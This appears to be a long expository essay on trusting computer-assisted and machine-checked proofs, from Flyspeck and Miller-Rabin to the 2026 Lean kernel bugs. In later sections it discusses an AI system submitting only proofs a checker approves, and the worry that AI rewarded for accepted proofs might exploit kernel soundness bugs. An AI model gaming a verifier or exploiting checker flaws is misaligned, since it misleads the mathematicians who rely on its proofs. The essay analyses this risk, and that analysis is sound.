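The figure of 99% was an expert estimate. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) quotes Jeffrey Lagarias's description of the review, which says that the referees checked many specific assertions in detail and found them essentially correct in every case. Spot checks like these are good evidence that errors are rare, but a poor way to find a single fatal one. A referee who checks a tenth of the assertions at random has only a 10% chance of finding that error. Much of the referees' confidence must therefore have come from their view that the general approach was sound.

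In January 2003, before the review was finished, Hales announced a project to produce a formal proof. He called it Flyspeck, after the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". Teams in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did much of the work, mostly in the proof assistant HOL Light. They finished the proof in August 2014. It took about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines of code.

They corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. The most significant was in the "main estimate", the hardest part of the text, and *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), by Hales and five colleagues, had already corrected it. So the referees were right about the theorem, but the text the journals published contained a real mistake.

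Flyspeck verified a rewritten version of the 1998 proof, not the original. Hales had rewritten it around a way of dividing space that Christian Marchal found in 2007, which made the text much shorter. The formal proof therefore supports the theorem but doesn't show that the original argument was sound, a limitation Pelc warned about for formal proofs in general.

### Three sources of error

A proof that depends on a calculation can fail because the program is wrong, the hardware malfunctions, or the calculation does not imply the theorem, and each of these problems needs a different check.

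The program that listed the tame graphs in 1998 had a mistake in a shortcut for symmetrical cases. Hales and colleagues discovered this only when they formalised that part of the proof. The original calculation happened not to use the faulty code, but the mistake later left two graphs out of an early draft of the revised proof. Such an omission leaves a gap in the proof, because each missing graph is a possible counterexample.

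A second, independently written program can catch such mistakes. The referees of the proof of the four colour theorem used one, and Hales and Ferguson wrote separate programs for their inequalities. But two programmers can misunderstand a task in the same way. A formal proof that the program is correct avoids this problem, as long as the specification is right.

For some calculations, a program can supply evidence that is easy to check, so the program itself does not have to be correct. Suppose an arrangement of balls would require *x* − 1.42*y* ≤ 3.15, *x* + *y* ≤ 6 and *x* ≥ 5. The last two conditions give *y* ≤ 1, and then the first gives *x* ≤ 4.57, which contradicts *x* ≥ 5. Flyspeck had to rule out 43,078 systems like this one, most of them much larger. Ordinary software worked out how to combine the inequalities into a contradiction, and HOL Light checked the arithmetic. If the software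 had made a mistake, HOL Light would have rejected the result.

Running a calculation again on different machines helps guard against hardware faults. If random faults spoil one run in a thousand, they will spoil both of two independent runs only once in a million, and even then the error will go unnoticed only if both runs give the same wrong answer. Verifying Flyspeck's inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud computers, and a second run at Radboud University in the Netherlands gave identical results. But a mistake in the program will usually recur in every run.

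The third source of error is the human argument that connects the calculation to the theorem. Schmidt's error and the mistake in the main estimate were both of this kind, and more computing would not have revealed either. Referees can and should read this part, but they missed both errors. Formalising the argument along with the program is a stronger check than refereeing.

Even then, people may have to connect separate parts of a proof by hand. The Munich group had verified the list of tame graphs in another proof assistant, Isabelle. The resulting theorem was translated into HOL Light, where the rest of the proof uses it as an assumption. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". The translation involved no mathematical reasoning, but neither system could confirm that the two statements mean the same thing, so people had to compare them.

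### From a single-purpose program to a shared kernel

Appel and Haken tested reducibility with programs that they and John Koch had written for this one theorem. The programs were in assembly language, a notation close to the computer's own instructions. The referees could compare the results with those of another program, but nobody could realistically confirm that the code was correct by reading it.

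By 2014, trusting these proofs mainly meant trusting general proof assistants. The kernel of HOL Light is only a few hundred lines long and uses ten rules of inference and three axioms. Many experts had examined it, and some had formally verified versions of it. Mark Adams also exported the main part of Flyspeck to a separately written system, HOL Zero, which accepted it. Gonthier notes that his proof of the four colour theorem still depends on a processor, an operating system, a compiler and Coq, but that people use and test all of these on many other jobs.

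Close inspection of a kernel's code is better evidence that the kernel is reliable than wide use is. Users will quickly notice if a kernel rejects a valid proof, but they may never notice if it accepts an invalid one, because the theorem will usually be true anyway. In 2014, HOL Light's kernel was far easier to inspect than the programs of 1976.

Flyspeck checked the list of tame graphs outside that kernel. The search passed through about two billion graphs, so Isabelle translated its definitions into an ordinary programming language and ran them. Hales reports later experiments suggesting that HOL Light could do the same job step by step in about 3,000 hours.

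People still had to check that the code produced the claimed theorem, that nobody had added an unapproved axiom, and that the definitions had their usual meanings. Adams thought anyone making these checks "must assume malicious intent", because someone under pressure to finish might exploit a flaw in the software.

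## Probabilistic tests and numerical evidence

The calculations behind the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture went through every case. For some questions, a computer can get a nearly certain answer much faster by trying a few cases at random. Cryptographic software uses one such method, the Miller–Rabin test, to find large primes. The test can give a wrong answer even if the program and the hardware work perfectly, but a theorem limits how often this happens. Mathematicians rely on such answers but do not accept them as proofs, and philosophers disagree about whether this refusal is justified.

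### How the Miller–Rabin test works

To test an odd number *N*:

1. Halve *N* − 1 until the result is odd. This gives *N* − 1 = 2ˢ × *t*, with *t* odd.
2. Choose a random whole number *a* from 1 to *N* − 1, called the base.
3. Find the remainder of *a*ᵗ on division by *N*. Square it and take the remainder again, until you have *s* remainders.
4. If the first remainder is 1, or any of them is *N* − 1, the number passes. Otherwise it is composite.

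Take *N* = 65. Since 64 = 2⁶ × 1, there are six remainders, and the first is the base itself.

- Base 2 gives 2, 4, 16, 61, 16, 61. None of these is 64, so 65 is composite.
- Base 14 gives 14, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, so again 65 is composite.
- Base 8 gives 8, 64, 1, 1, 1, 1. The second remainder is 64, so 65 passes.

A prime *N* passes with every base. By a theorem of Fermat's, squaring the last remainder gives 1. When *N* is prime, only the remainders 1 and *N* − 1 have squares that leave remainder 1, so the first 1 in the sequence must come right after *N* − 1, unless the sequence starts with 1. Base 14 breaks this rule for 65. The number 14² − 1 = 13 × 15 is a multiple of 65, but 65 divides neither 13 nor 15, which could not happen if 65 were prime.

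A base that exposes a composite number is called a witness. For 65, every base from 1 to 64 is a witness except 1, 8, 18, 47, 57 and 64. Lecture notes from MIT (2025) credit Louis Monier and Michael Rabin with proving independently that, for any odd composite number above 9, at most a quarter of the bases are not witnesses. If we choose *k* bases at random and independently, a composite number therefore passes all *k* rounds with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. For 20 rounds, this bound is less than one in a trillion.

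The error bound holds only if the bases are chosen at random. In 1995 François Arnault published a 397-digit composite number that passes the test with every base below 307. The mathematical software Maple classified it as prime because its version of the test always used the bases 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11.

### The probability that the number is prime

The probability that a composite number passes k rounds of the test is at most 4⁻ᵏ. The probability that a number that has passed is composite is different, because it also depends on how common primes were among the numbers we might have tested.

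Suppose we choose a random odd number with 1,024 binary digits, a typical size in cryptography. About 1 in 355 of these numbers is prime, so the odds are about 354 to 1 that ours is composite. Passing the test raises the odds that the number is prime, much as passing review raises the odds that a paper is correct. Each round the number passes multiplies its odds of being prime by at least 4, so passing *k* rounds multiplies them by at least 4ᵏ.

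After five rounds this factor is 1,024, so the odds that the number is prime are at least 1,024 to 354. The probability that it is composite could still be as high as about a quarter, even though a composite number would pass five rounds less than once in a thousand tries. After 20 rounds, the probability that it is composite is at most 354 × 4⁻²⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The true figure is far smaller, because most composite numbers have many fewer misleading bases than the theorem allows.

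If someone else supplies the number, we no longer know how likely it was to be prime before the test. If they picked it from a list that contains no primes, it will occasionally pass but will still be composite.

### Deterministic proofs and record primes

A deterministic test uses no random choices, and its answer is certain if someone carries it out correctly. The simplest is to divide *N* by every number up to its square root, but this takes far too long for a number with hundreds of digits. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the first deterministic method whose running time provably grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits. They also cite Vaughan Pratt's observation that every prime has a short certificate, a few numbers from which anyone can verify that it is prime.

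The certificate for 17 is the number 3. When divided by 17, 3⁸ leaves remainder 16 and 3¹⁶ leaves remainder 1. Since 2 is the only prime factor of 16, the powers of 3 must run through 16 different remainders before they repeat. That is only possible if none of the numbers from 1 to 16 shares a factor greater than 1 with 17, so 17 is prime. The reader can check this proof without knowing how anyone found 3.

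The Miller–Rabin test began as a deterministic test. In the 1970s Gary Miller showed that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, every composite number has a small witness, so the bases need not be chosen at random. PrimePages' *Miller's test* gives the limit as 2(ln *N*)², which means trying about a million bases for a 1,024-bit number. Until November 2026, passing them all proved that a number was prime only on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. Alpöge has removed that assumption by proving the hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, the case Miller's test requires. Rubinstein explains on his verification page why the formal statements in Lean express that hypothesis.

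This makes no practical difference, since other deterministic tests are faster and testing random bases is faster still. Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) says the proof changes "nothing at all" for cryptography.

The search for record primes combines both kinds of test. In the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), volunteers look for primes of the form *N* = 2ᵖ − 1. Their computers first check *N* for small factors. If they find none, they start with 3 and square it *p* times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *N* each time. If *N* is prime, the final remainder must be 9. For *N* = 31 and *p* = 5, the remainders are 9, 19, 20, 28 and 9, so 31 passes. Since the base is always 3, the bound 4⁻ᵏ does not apply.

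GIMPS also has a deterministic test, the Lucas–Lehmer test, which takes about as long. It starts with 4 and repeatedly squares and subtracts 2, again keeping only the remainder, and *N* is prime exactly when the result after *p* − 2 steps is 0. For 31 the sequence is 4, 14, 8, 0. The project runs the probabilistic test first because a calculation of this size can take days or weeks on a home computer, and hardware faults are a real danger. Robert Gerbicz found a way to detect nearly all such faults in a chain of pure squarings with little extra computation, but it does not work for the Lucas–Lehmer test. The probabilistic test can also produce a certificate that lets another machine confirm the calculation in less than 1% of the original time, though this shows only that the computer did the squarings correctly, not that *N* is prime.

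When a number passes a probable-prime test, GIMPS runs the Lucas–Lehmer test on it, using different programs and hardware. On 11 October 2024, a test on a processor in Dublin indicated that 2^136,279,841 − 1 was probably prime. The next day, a Lucas–Lehmer test on another processor in San Antonio confirmed that it was prime. After further checks, GIMPS announced the prime, which has 41,024,320 digits.

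### Should such evidence count as proof?

The philosopher Don Fallis thinks mathematicians have no good epistemic reason, one based on gaining knowledge or avoiding error, to reject probabilistic proofs. *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (Fallis, 2002) quotes the computer scientist David Harel, who joked that very probable answers will do for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival", but not for mathematics. Fallis considers the goals that might explain this attitude and concludes that each either fails to distinguish probabilistic proofs from deductive ones or gives no real benefit.

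Fallis first argued that dividing by every number up to the square root, which counts as a proof, is less reliable than the Miller–Rabin test because it needs many more calculations, each of which can go wrong. His conclusion seems right, but there is a better reason for it than the number of calculations. If a composite number has only one factor below its square root, a mistake in that one division is enough to make it look prime. In the Miller–Rabin test, most random bases reveal that a composite number is not prime, so a mistake would have to hide this for every such base tested.

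Another possible goal is finding errors later. We can reread a written proof if we doubt it, but we can't do that with a list of random bases. Fallis replied that rereading often fails, as it did for the two groups of topologists who could not find the mistake in each other's work. If we doubt a probabilistic test, we can try more bases, which will almost certainly show that a composite number is composite. He also considered understanding as a goal, but a proof that divides a number by thousands of others does not explain why it is prime either.

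Fallis admitted that deductive proofs meet one goal that probabilistic proofs do not, which is to guarantee the conclusion if every step is correct. But people make mistakes in both, so he did not see what mathematicians gain from a guarantee that holds only in principle. In a mailing-list message, *more on probabilistic proofs*, he said he was inclined to think that statements confirmed probabilistically ought to appear in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

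*Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) proposed a goal that Fallis had missed, transferability. A proof is transferable if its text alone can convince an expert, without trust in how the author produced it. Anyone who doubts the author of a deductive proof can check each step. But suppose an author claims that 65 is prime and reports that it passed a probabilistic primality test with the bases 8, 18, 47 and 57. The calculations are all correct, but 65 is not prime. Passing the test is evidence of primality only if the author chose the bases at random, which a reader can't verify from the text.

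Easwaran pointed out that even if everyone agreed on a fixed list of bases, such as successive digits of π, an author might choose the number to fit the list. Arnault's composite number shows that this can be done. Easwaran claimed only that transferability describes what mathematicians accept, and left open whether they should insist on it. Natural scientists do without transferability, because readers of an experimental paper have to believe that the experiment took place.

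Jackson (2009) answered in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that readers can choose their own bases. An author's list of bases only records what the author did, like a remark that the author first proved a lemma in another way. The author passes on the claim that the number is prime and a method for confirming it. Jackson compared this to a written proof with gaps, which different readers fill in differently. If a paper uses the fact that 3/10 < 4/13, one reader may cross-multiply and another may compare decimals.

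Jackson is right that the reader doesn't have to trust the author. But filling a gap in a proof produces a complete argument that others can check, while rerunning the test produces new evidence that the next reader must again trust or replace. The difference is real, though perhaps not large enough to justify rejecting every probabilistic proof. Fallis took that view of Easwaran's proposal in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, where he grants that he had overlooked the goals of mathematicians as a group.

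Hamami objects on different grounds in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*. Suppose we know *N* is prime because it passed 20 rounds. We also know that a prime has no witnesses, so we can deduce that a base we haven't tried, say 1,000, is not a witness. But all our evidence about base 1,000 comes from a random draw of other bases. Most philosophers deny that someone holding a lottery ticket can know from the odds alone that it will lose. If they are right, we don't know that 1,000 is not a witness, so we didn't know that *N* was prime.

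This argument may well explain why people hesitate to say "know". It does not answer Fallis's complaint, because it does not show that someone who relies on the test is more likely to be wrong than someone who relies on a long deductive proof. The dispute matters little in practice for prime numbers, because a deterministic proof usually takes only a reasonable amount of computation.

### Proofs that are broken but fixable

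Deductive proofs also pose a problem for transferability. Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell observed that mathematicians accept some proofs that contain mistakes, as long as experts can correct the mistakes without significant new mathematics. Philosophers have since used the term "BF proof" for a proof that is broken and fixable. A proof is broken if it has at least one error that makes the argument incorrect as written and that a typical expert would not immediately see how to fix.

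Mathematicians have accepted several proofs despite their flaws. Kleiner and Lott pointed out some incorrect statements in Perelman's preprints and found that his own methods could correct them. Camille Jordan published a proof that a closed curve that never crosses itself divides the plane into exactly two parts. The proof long had a reputation as hopeless, but many mathematicians now consider its flaws modest. The classification of finite simple groups depended on a faulty step by Walter for 40 years.

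A BF proof is not transferable, because its text does not contain everything an expert needs. The reader must notice the error and find a repair, which may take inventiveness. So either mathematicians should not have accepted these proofs, or transferability is not a requirement.

One solution splits transferability into two requirements. An expert must be able to examine every step independently, and the text must be correct and complete enough to convince an expert as it stands. Mathematicians seem to insist on the first, but for the second they require only that the proof be correct in outline and that the community be able to repair the rest. A confused exam answer that the teacher could turn into a proof still fails, because it has no workable plan of its own.

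On this account, mathematicians can accept Walter's step and still reject a Miller–Rabin test. Walter's step was wrong, but readers could examine it, and Axiom's agents refuted it with a specific group. No one can tell from an author's list of bases whether the author chose them at random. The account describes mathematicians' behaviour better than Easwaran's original proposal did, but it also makes acceptance depend on predicting that experts could repair any error, and such predictions have been wrong before.

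### Zeilberger's priced theorems

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted in 1993 that mathematicians would stop insisting on complete proofs. He imagined an abstract from around 2100 stating that Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true with probability greater than 0.99999, and that settling it completely would cost $10 billion. He thought few people would want to pay for the remaining certainty.

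For some statements, we can calculate how strong the evidence from a random test is. Suppose we want to know whether two complicated formulas, each a polynomial of degree at most 100, are equal for every *x*. Two different polynomials of this kind agree for at most 100 values of *x*, so if we choose *x* at random from 100,000 numbers, they will agree at most one time in a thousand. Agreement at that value is therefore strong evidence that the formulas are equal, and agreement at 100 other values as well would prove it.

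Fallis lists Zeilberger among a few mathematicians who would change current practice, because some theorems may have no proof short enough for any person or computer to produce. That may still be true, but complete proofs have become easier to obtain in a way Zeilberger did not predict. Now that AI systems can formalise a result as hard as Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians have less reason to settle for probable theorems.

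His example also has a difficulty of its own. Nobody knows how to assign Goldbach's conjecture a probability like 0.99999.

### Numerical evidence that misled mathematicians

People have checked Goldbach's conjecture for a huge number of cases and found no exception. Easwaran explains why this evidence differs from that of a Miller–Rabin test. Each random base in that test provably exposes a composite *N* with probability at least 3/4. No theorem establishes how often even numbers would violate Goldbach's conjecture if it were false, and there might be only one exception, far beyond the reach of any computer.

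Even random checking would not help much. If 1,000 even numbers chosen at random from some range all satisfy the conjecture, we can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of the even numbers in that range are exceptions, but the conjecture is that there are none.

A pattern in number theory can hold for every number anyone has checked and still be false. Let π(*x*) be the number of primes up to *x*, and let li(*x*), the logarithmic integral, be a standard estimate of it. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. According to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, the estimate has been too high in every check up to 10¹⁹. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(*x*) − li(*x*) changes sign infinitely often, so the estimate is sometimes too low. Later work located a sign change near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

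Checking more numbers by computer would have helped little, because the occasional large fluctuations that Littlewood found grow very slowly. Relative to the usual size of the difference, they grow like log log log *x*, which is about 1.3 when *x* is 10¹⁹ and only 1.9 when *x* is 10³¹⁶.

The other pattern is the Mertens conjecture. Each positive whole number has the value 0 if a prime divides it more than once. Otherwise its value is +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The conjecture is that for every *x* above 1, the sum of the values up to *x* lies strictly between −√*x* and √*x*. For *x* = 10, the values are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1. They add up to −1, well within the bounds of about ±3.2. If true, the conjecture would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved the conjecture false, without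 finding a specific number for which it fails. Later calculations found none up to 10¹⁶.

The Riemann hypothesis also has numerical support, but it remains unproven. Mathematicians have other reasons to believe it, because it would explain and connect many results. Numerical evidence helps them choose which statements to try to prove. But they can't use it to determine how likely a statement is to be true without a theorem about what the numerical results would look like if the statement were false.

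### Why asking an AI 20 times is different

If an AI model says 20 times that a proof is correct, its answers don't justify the same confidence as 20 rounds of the Miller–Rabin test. The probability that a composite number passes all 20 rounds is at most 4⁻²⁰, because each round has at most a one-in-four chance of being wrong, independently of the others. No theorem establishes that an AI model's answers meet these conditions for every incorrect proof.

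Consider a model that checks incorrect proofs. For 95% of them, it has a 10% chance of missing the error each time it looks. The other 5% contain a kind of error that it never notices. On average, it wrongly approves an incorrect proof 14.5% of the time, which is better than the 25% that the Miller–Rabin theorem allows. But the probability that it approves an incorrect proof 20 times in a row is

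0.95 × 0.1²⁰ + 0.05,

or about 5%. Nearly all of this comes from the errors it never notices, and asking 1,000 times would not reduce it.

These figures are invented, but the problem is general. Each answer may involve fresh randomness, as each round of Miller–Rabin does, but all the answers come from the same model with the same training, so it will tend to miss the same errors again. Tests on sample problems can measure the average error rate, whereas the Miller–Rabin theorem bounds the error rate for every composite number, including the worst case.

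The problem gets worse if an AI system writes many proofs and submits only those that a particular checker approves, because it will then tend to submit proofs with errors that the checker misses. Arnault did much the same on purpose when he constructed a composite number that passed Maple's primality test, which used fixed bases.

If the model instead gives a counterexample to one of the steps, we can check it ourselves, just as we can check a witness that a number is composite.

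### Interactive and probabilistically checkable proofs

Interactive proofs can provide a bound like 4⁻ᵏ even when whoever supplies the proof can't be trusted. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced them in 1985. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that may be very powerful and dishonest. The verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and the probability that any prover gets a false claim accepted has a fixed limit.

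Suppose the prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful enough prover can always answer correctly if the networks are different, but can only guess if they are the same, because the shuffled copy then contains no information about which one the verifier picked. A false claim survives 20 rounds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

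Here the rounds are independent because the verifier makes the random choices. It does not matter whether the prover is a person or an AI system, how it was built, or what its goals are. GIMPS confirms long calculations with certificates that adapt the same idea, using a fixed formula in place of the verifier's random questions.

In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved that one can rewrite any formal proof as a probabilistically checkable proof, in which a verifier needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. If no valid proof of the allowed length exists, the verifier rejects any purported proof with probability at least 1/2, and repeating the check makes the chance of wrongly accepting one as small as one likes. The method encodes the proof in the values of polynomials. Because two different polynomials agree at only a few points,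 a mistake in one step of the original proof shows up almost everywhere in the encoding.

For mathematics, this result mostly shows what is possible in principle. The rewriting takes a lot of computation, and a computer can usually read the whole formal proof anyway, even one as long as Alpöge's. Related methods could help an author who wants to keep a proof private. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh presented zkPi, a system that can convince others that a Lean theorem has a proof without revealing the proof.

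Some researchers have begun to train AI models as provers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Goldwasser and two colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to prove each answer to a fixed verifier. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 24 and 42 is 6, it is enough to show that 6 divides both and that 6 = 2 × 24 − 42, since any number that divides both must also divide 6. The best version of the model gave a correct answer with an acceptable proof about 96% of the time. The verifier rejected its output in the remaining cases, so the user got no answer rather than a wrong one.

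This works because someone had already designed a verifier for the problem and proved it reliable. In the same year, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could check. They also trained the strong model to produce convincing wrong solutions, so that the weaker one would learn to reject them. The weaker model improved, and people found the solutions easier to judge. But the verifier was itself a trained model, and no theorem limits how often it accepts a wrong solution.

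## What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof assistant's kernel is also a verifier. Unlike the verifier in an interactive proof, it makes no random choices and checks every step, so it can accept an invalid proof only if it is faulty. In July 2026, a fault in Lean's kernel led it to accept a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. By the time Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis four months later, Lean's developers had repaired the kernel and added new ones.

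### How a kernel checks a proof

Lean treats each statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and each proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The following code proves that if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". The second line is a function that takes a proof *h* of "*p* and *q*", which consists of a proof of *p* followed by a proof of *q*, and swaps the two parts. To check it, the kernel works out the type of each piece. Since `h.2` is a proof of *q* and `h.1` is a proof of *p*, the pair is a proof of "*q* and *p*", as the theorem requires. If the author had forgotten to swap the parts, the pair would have been a proof of "*p* and *q*", and Lean would have rejected it because the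 types didn't match.

The kernel can also calculate. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, it evaluates the left side, gets 4, and applies the rule that everything equals itself. It doesn't have to search for an argument or assess whether a step is obvious.

The kernel also checks definitions. A Lean user can introduce a new type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel has to check that such a definition is safe, because an unsafe one can lead to a contradiction, from which every statement follows. A soundness bug, an error that lets the kernel accept a false statement, can therefore let it accept any statement.

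Developers keep kernels small so that mistakes elsewhere in the system do no harm. Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel is still too big. He points out that set theory and the logic of HOL Light start from very few principles. Developers of such systems construct recursive functions and data types from those principles, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel instead has built-in rules for data types. Paulson advises people whose main concern is soundness to use HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that has its own correctness proof.

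Lean stores every proof as a complete object that a separately written program can recheck. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. He is probably right that a smaller kernel would have fewer bugs, but stored proofs make it much easier for outsiders to write their own checkers.

### Axioms and logic

Because a kernel only confirms that a theorem follows from axioms, a reader also has to know which axioms the proof used. Anyone can add an axiom to Lean, even a false one, or put `sorry` in place of a proof. The command `#print axioms` reveals both. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved something, the command should list nothing except three standard axioms:

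- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal
- `Quot.sound`: when we group objects by a relation, related objects become equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction
- `Classical.choice`: we can pick an element from any collection that has one

Together these imply that every statement is either true or false, as mathematicians normally assume.

Lean's logic is a form of type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced to avoid the paradoxes of early set theory. Most mathematicians learn set theory instead and may wonder whether Lean's logic is safe. Hales points them to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The translation back needs a somewhat stronger set theory, with extra axioms about very large infinite sets called inaccessible cardinals. A contradiction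 in the type theory would therefore produce one in that stronger set theory, and few mathematicians expect one there.

Werner's result concerns the logic as written on paper. A program that implements it can still contain mistakes.

### The soundness bugs of 2026

In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, recalls that for many years people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel. He writes that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and there was a short spike of discoveries in Lean and other proof assistants. Paulson mentions several bugs in the kernel of Rocq and a few in Isabelle, both older than Lean.

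Patrick Hulin found one of the Lean bugs with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. The kernel had failed to reject certain incomplete expressions. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this, and such a program already had simpler ways to fake a result.

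The Collatz bug was more serious. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey had written in the programming language Rust.

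Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to its essential flaw and reported it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers had a fix within an hour. He explains that the kernel had not fully checked one kind of data-type definition. Nanoda did check those definitions but lacked an unrelated check, and the disproof exploited both omissions. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda problem, and the latest version no longer had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

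After that, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes, all since fixed. De Moura reports that nanoda caught every one. Two days earlier, Paulson had written that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Selsam's examples came from a deliberate search, so they had misled nobody, but they show that a second kernel can catch errors of this kind.

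In September the security company Trail of Bits published a nonsensical one-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean had marked as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the company's staff found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to review code. This time the fault was in Lean's runtime rather than its kernel. The runtime, which is the code that supports Lean programs while they run, mishandled pieces of text.

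An author writing ordinary Lean would almost certainly not have hit the Collatz bug by accident, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the same mistake. The danger comes from an author looking for a shortcut, and some people worried that an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might look for one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

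### Using more than one kernel

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, had 36 entries by December. It runs each checker on valid and invalid proofs, and ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept.

A second kernel, like a second referee, helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. If two kernels each wrongly accept 1 in 1,000 invalid proofs, and half of the invalid proofs accepted by one are also accepted by the other, both will accept 1 in 2,000, so the second kernel only halves the risk. Some kernels do share errors. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because he had based that part of his program on the official one.

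The calculation assumes that nobody chose the proof to exploit flaws in both kernels. Both kernels accepted the invalid Collatz disproof, much as Maple accepted Arnault's composite number as prime. But getting the disproof past both kernels required two separate bugs, and a current version of nanoda would have rejected it.

A kernel with its own correctness proof offers a different kind of protection. Breitner first tried to write a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. It handled a large part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. He then turned to con-leche, a kernel written in Lean. Claude wrote both the program and its correctness proof under his supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

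The correctness proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which means we can interpret all the accepted definitions and theorems as true facts about sets. The statement 0 = 1 has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel and contradictions in the logic it implements, provided the set theory is consistent. The correctness proof does not slow con-leche down, and con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

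The compiler that turns con-leche into machine instructions could still introduce an error, as could Lean's runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the kernel into a Rust version called con-ron, and proved with the verification tool Aeneas that it follows the same checking algorithm. Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have exactly the same fault as Lean's, so checking a proof with both kernels protects against most such errors. Lean has included both kernels since October 2026.

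### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November the number theorist Kevin Buzzard explained how to interpret the claim that a proof "is checked in Lean". OpenAI had recently released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code, and readers disagreed about what the code showed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, tells them to ask four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
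2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the stated theorem?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Only the first question requires mathematical judgement. Computers can largely answer the others, but someone has to run the checks, and for many of OpenAI's theorems nobody had done so systematically.

Even compiling the code can be hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile the 13 million lines in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could not damage his files, and quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

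Code can compile without proving the theorem people think it proves. Lean lets authors redefine familiar symbols, so a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem might use a different meaning of "natural number" or "+". To guard against this, the Lean developers provide a program called `comparator`. Someone first writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem in trusted terms, with `sorry` in place of a proof. According to Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean packages, the user gives `comparator` this file, the author's solution, the theorem names and a list of permitted axioms. `comparator` then checks that the solution proves the same statement using only those axioms.

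### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released his code eight days after Buzzard's post. It contains 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, according to pengowray's *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The accompanying announcement was only four pages long, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026).

 

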